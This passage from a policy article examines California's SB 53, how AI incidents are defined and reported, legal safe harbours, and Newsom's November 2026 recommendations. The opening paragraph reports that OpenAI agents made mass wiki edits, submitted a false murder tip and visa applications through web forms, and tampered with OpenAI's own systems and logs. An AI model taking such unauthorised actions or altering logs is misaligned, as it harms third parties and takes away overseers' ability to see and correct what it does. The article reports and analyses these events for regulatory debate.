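OpenAI's definition would also leave out much of what happened in 2026. The OpenAI agents that made 15,000 edits to a German wiki wrote on a public site, so they probably didn't compromise confidential information. The visa applications and the false murder tip went through public web forms. Agents that tampered with OpenAI's own systems and logs had no third-party victim. Under this definition, the company would have had to report the incident it had already announced, but probably not the one Reuters revealed two weeks later.

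Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request itself, since the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53, given how it had behaved while the bill was under consideration. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said companies couldn't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". Whatever its motives, a developer that knows its own failures is well placed to say which rules would catch them, but it could also propose rules that leave out the failures it would rather not disclose.

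Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so. But the bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have noticed OpenAI's agents misbehaving in May. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, said they didn't regret it, and Khanna argued that regulation should be federal.

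### Reports as evidence in court

The new federal guidance adds to the worry that candid reports will help people sue. Hoefer notes that the agencies want root-cause analyses, tamper-resistant logs and reports on what went wrong, and a root-cause analysis that traces a failure to a manager's decision is close to an admission of fault.

California's SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public records system, which spares companies some bad publicity. But it contains no general promise that the state won't use a report against the company that filed it, and it allows the attorney general, who can seek penalties under the same law, to pass reports to other authorities. A cautious lawyer will therefore still edit each report closely. The public loses access to the reports, and the state doesn't get the frankness that a full safe harbour might encourage.

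GovAI proposes only a pilot of safe harbours, which seems right because there is little evidence that immunity alone increases reporting. One version would bar the use of a report in a lawsuit but still give victims access to the underlying logs and emails. Engineers could then write down what they think happened without their account being used against the company in court. This wouldn't help a company that is mainly worried about what its logs would reveal.

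### Can these laws generate the evidence to improve them?

Defenders of SB 53 see it as a deliberately modest first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but harm may come first if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can rest on better information. AEI likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

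The argument works better for some parts of the law than for others. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These duties produce evidence even when nothing has gone wrong, but the incident reports produce almost none until somebody is hurt. In the law's first summer, the most informative failures yet recorded fell below its reporting threshold, and California learned about them from company announcements and the press. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

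On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Independent testers could provide the check that ARI found missing, because the state would no longer depend on companies to notice and classify their own failures. Newsom has already signed bills that create a framework for such testers and a register of AI auditors.

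The November plans are recommendations, not law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the Legislature and his successor will decide what becomes of them. His spokesperson had earlier answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the review the law requires is narrower. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law doesn't require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face case.
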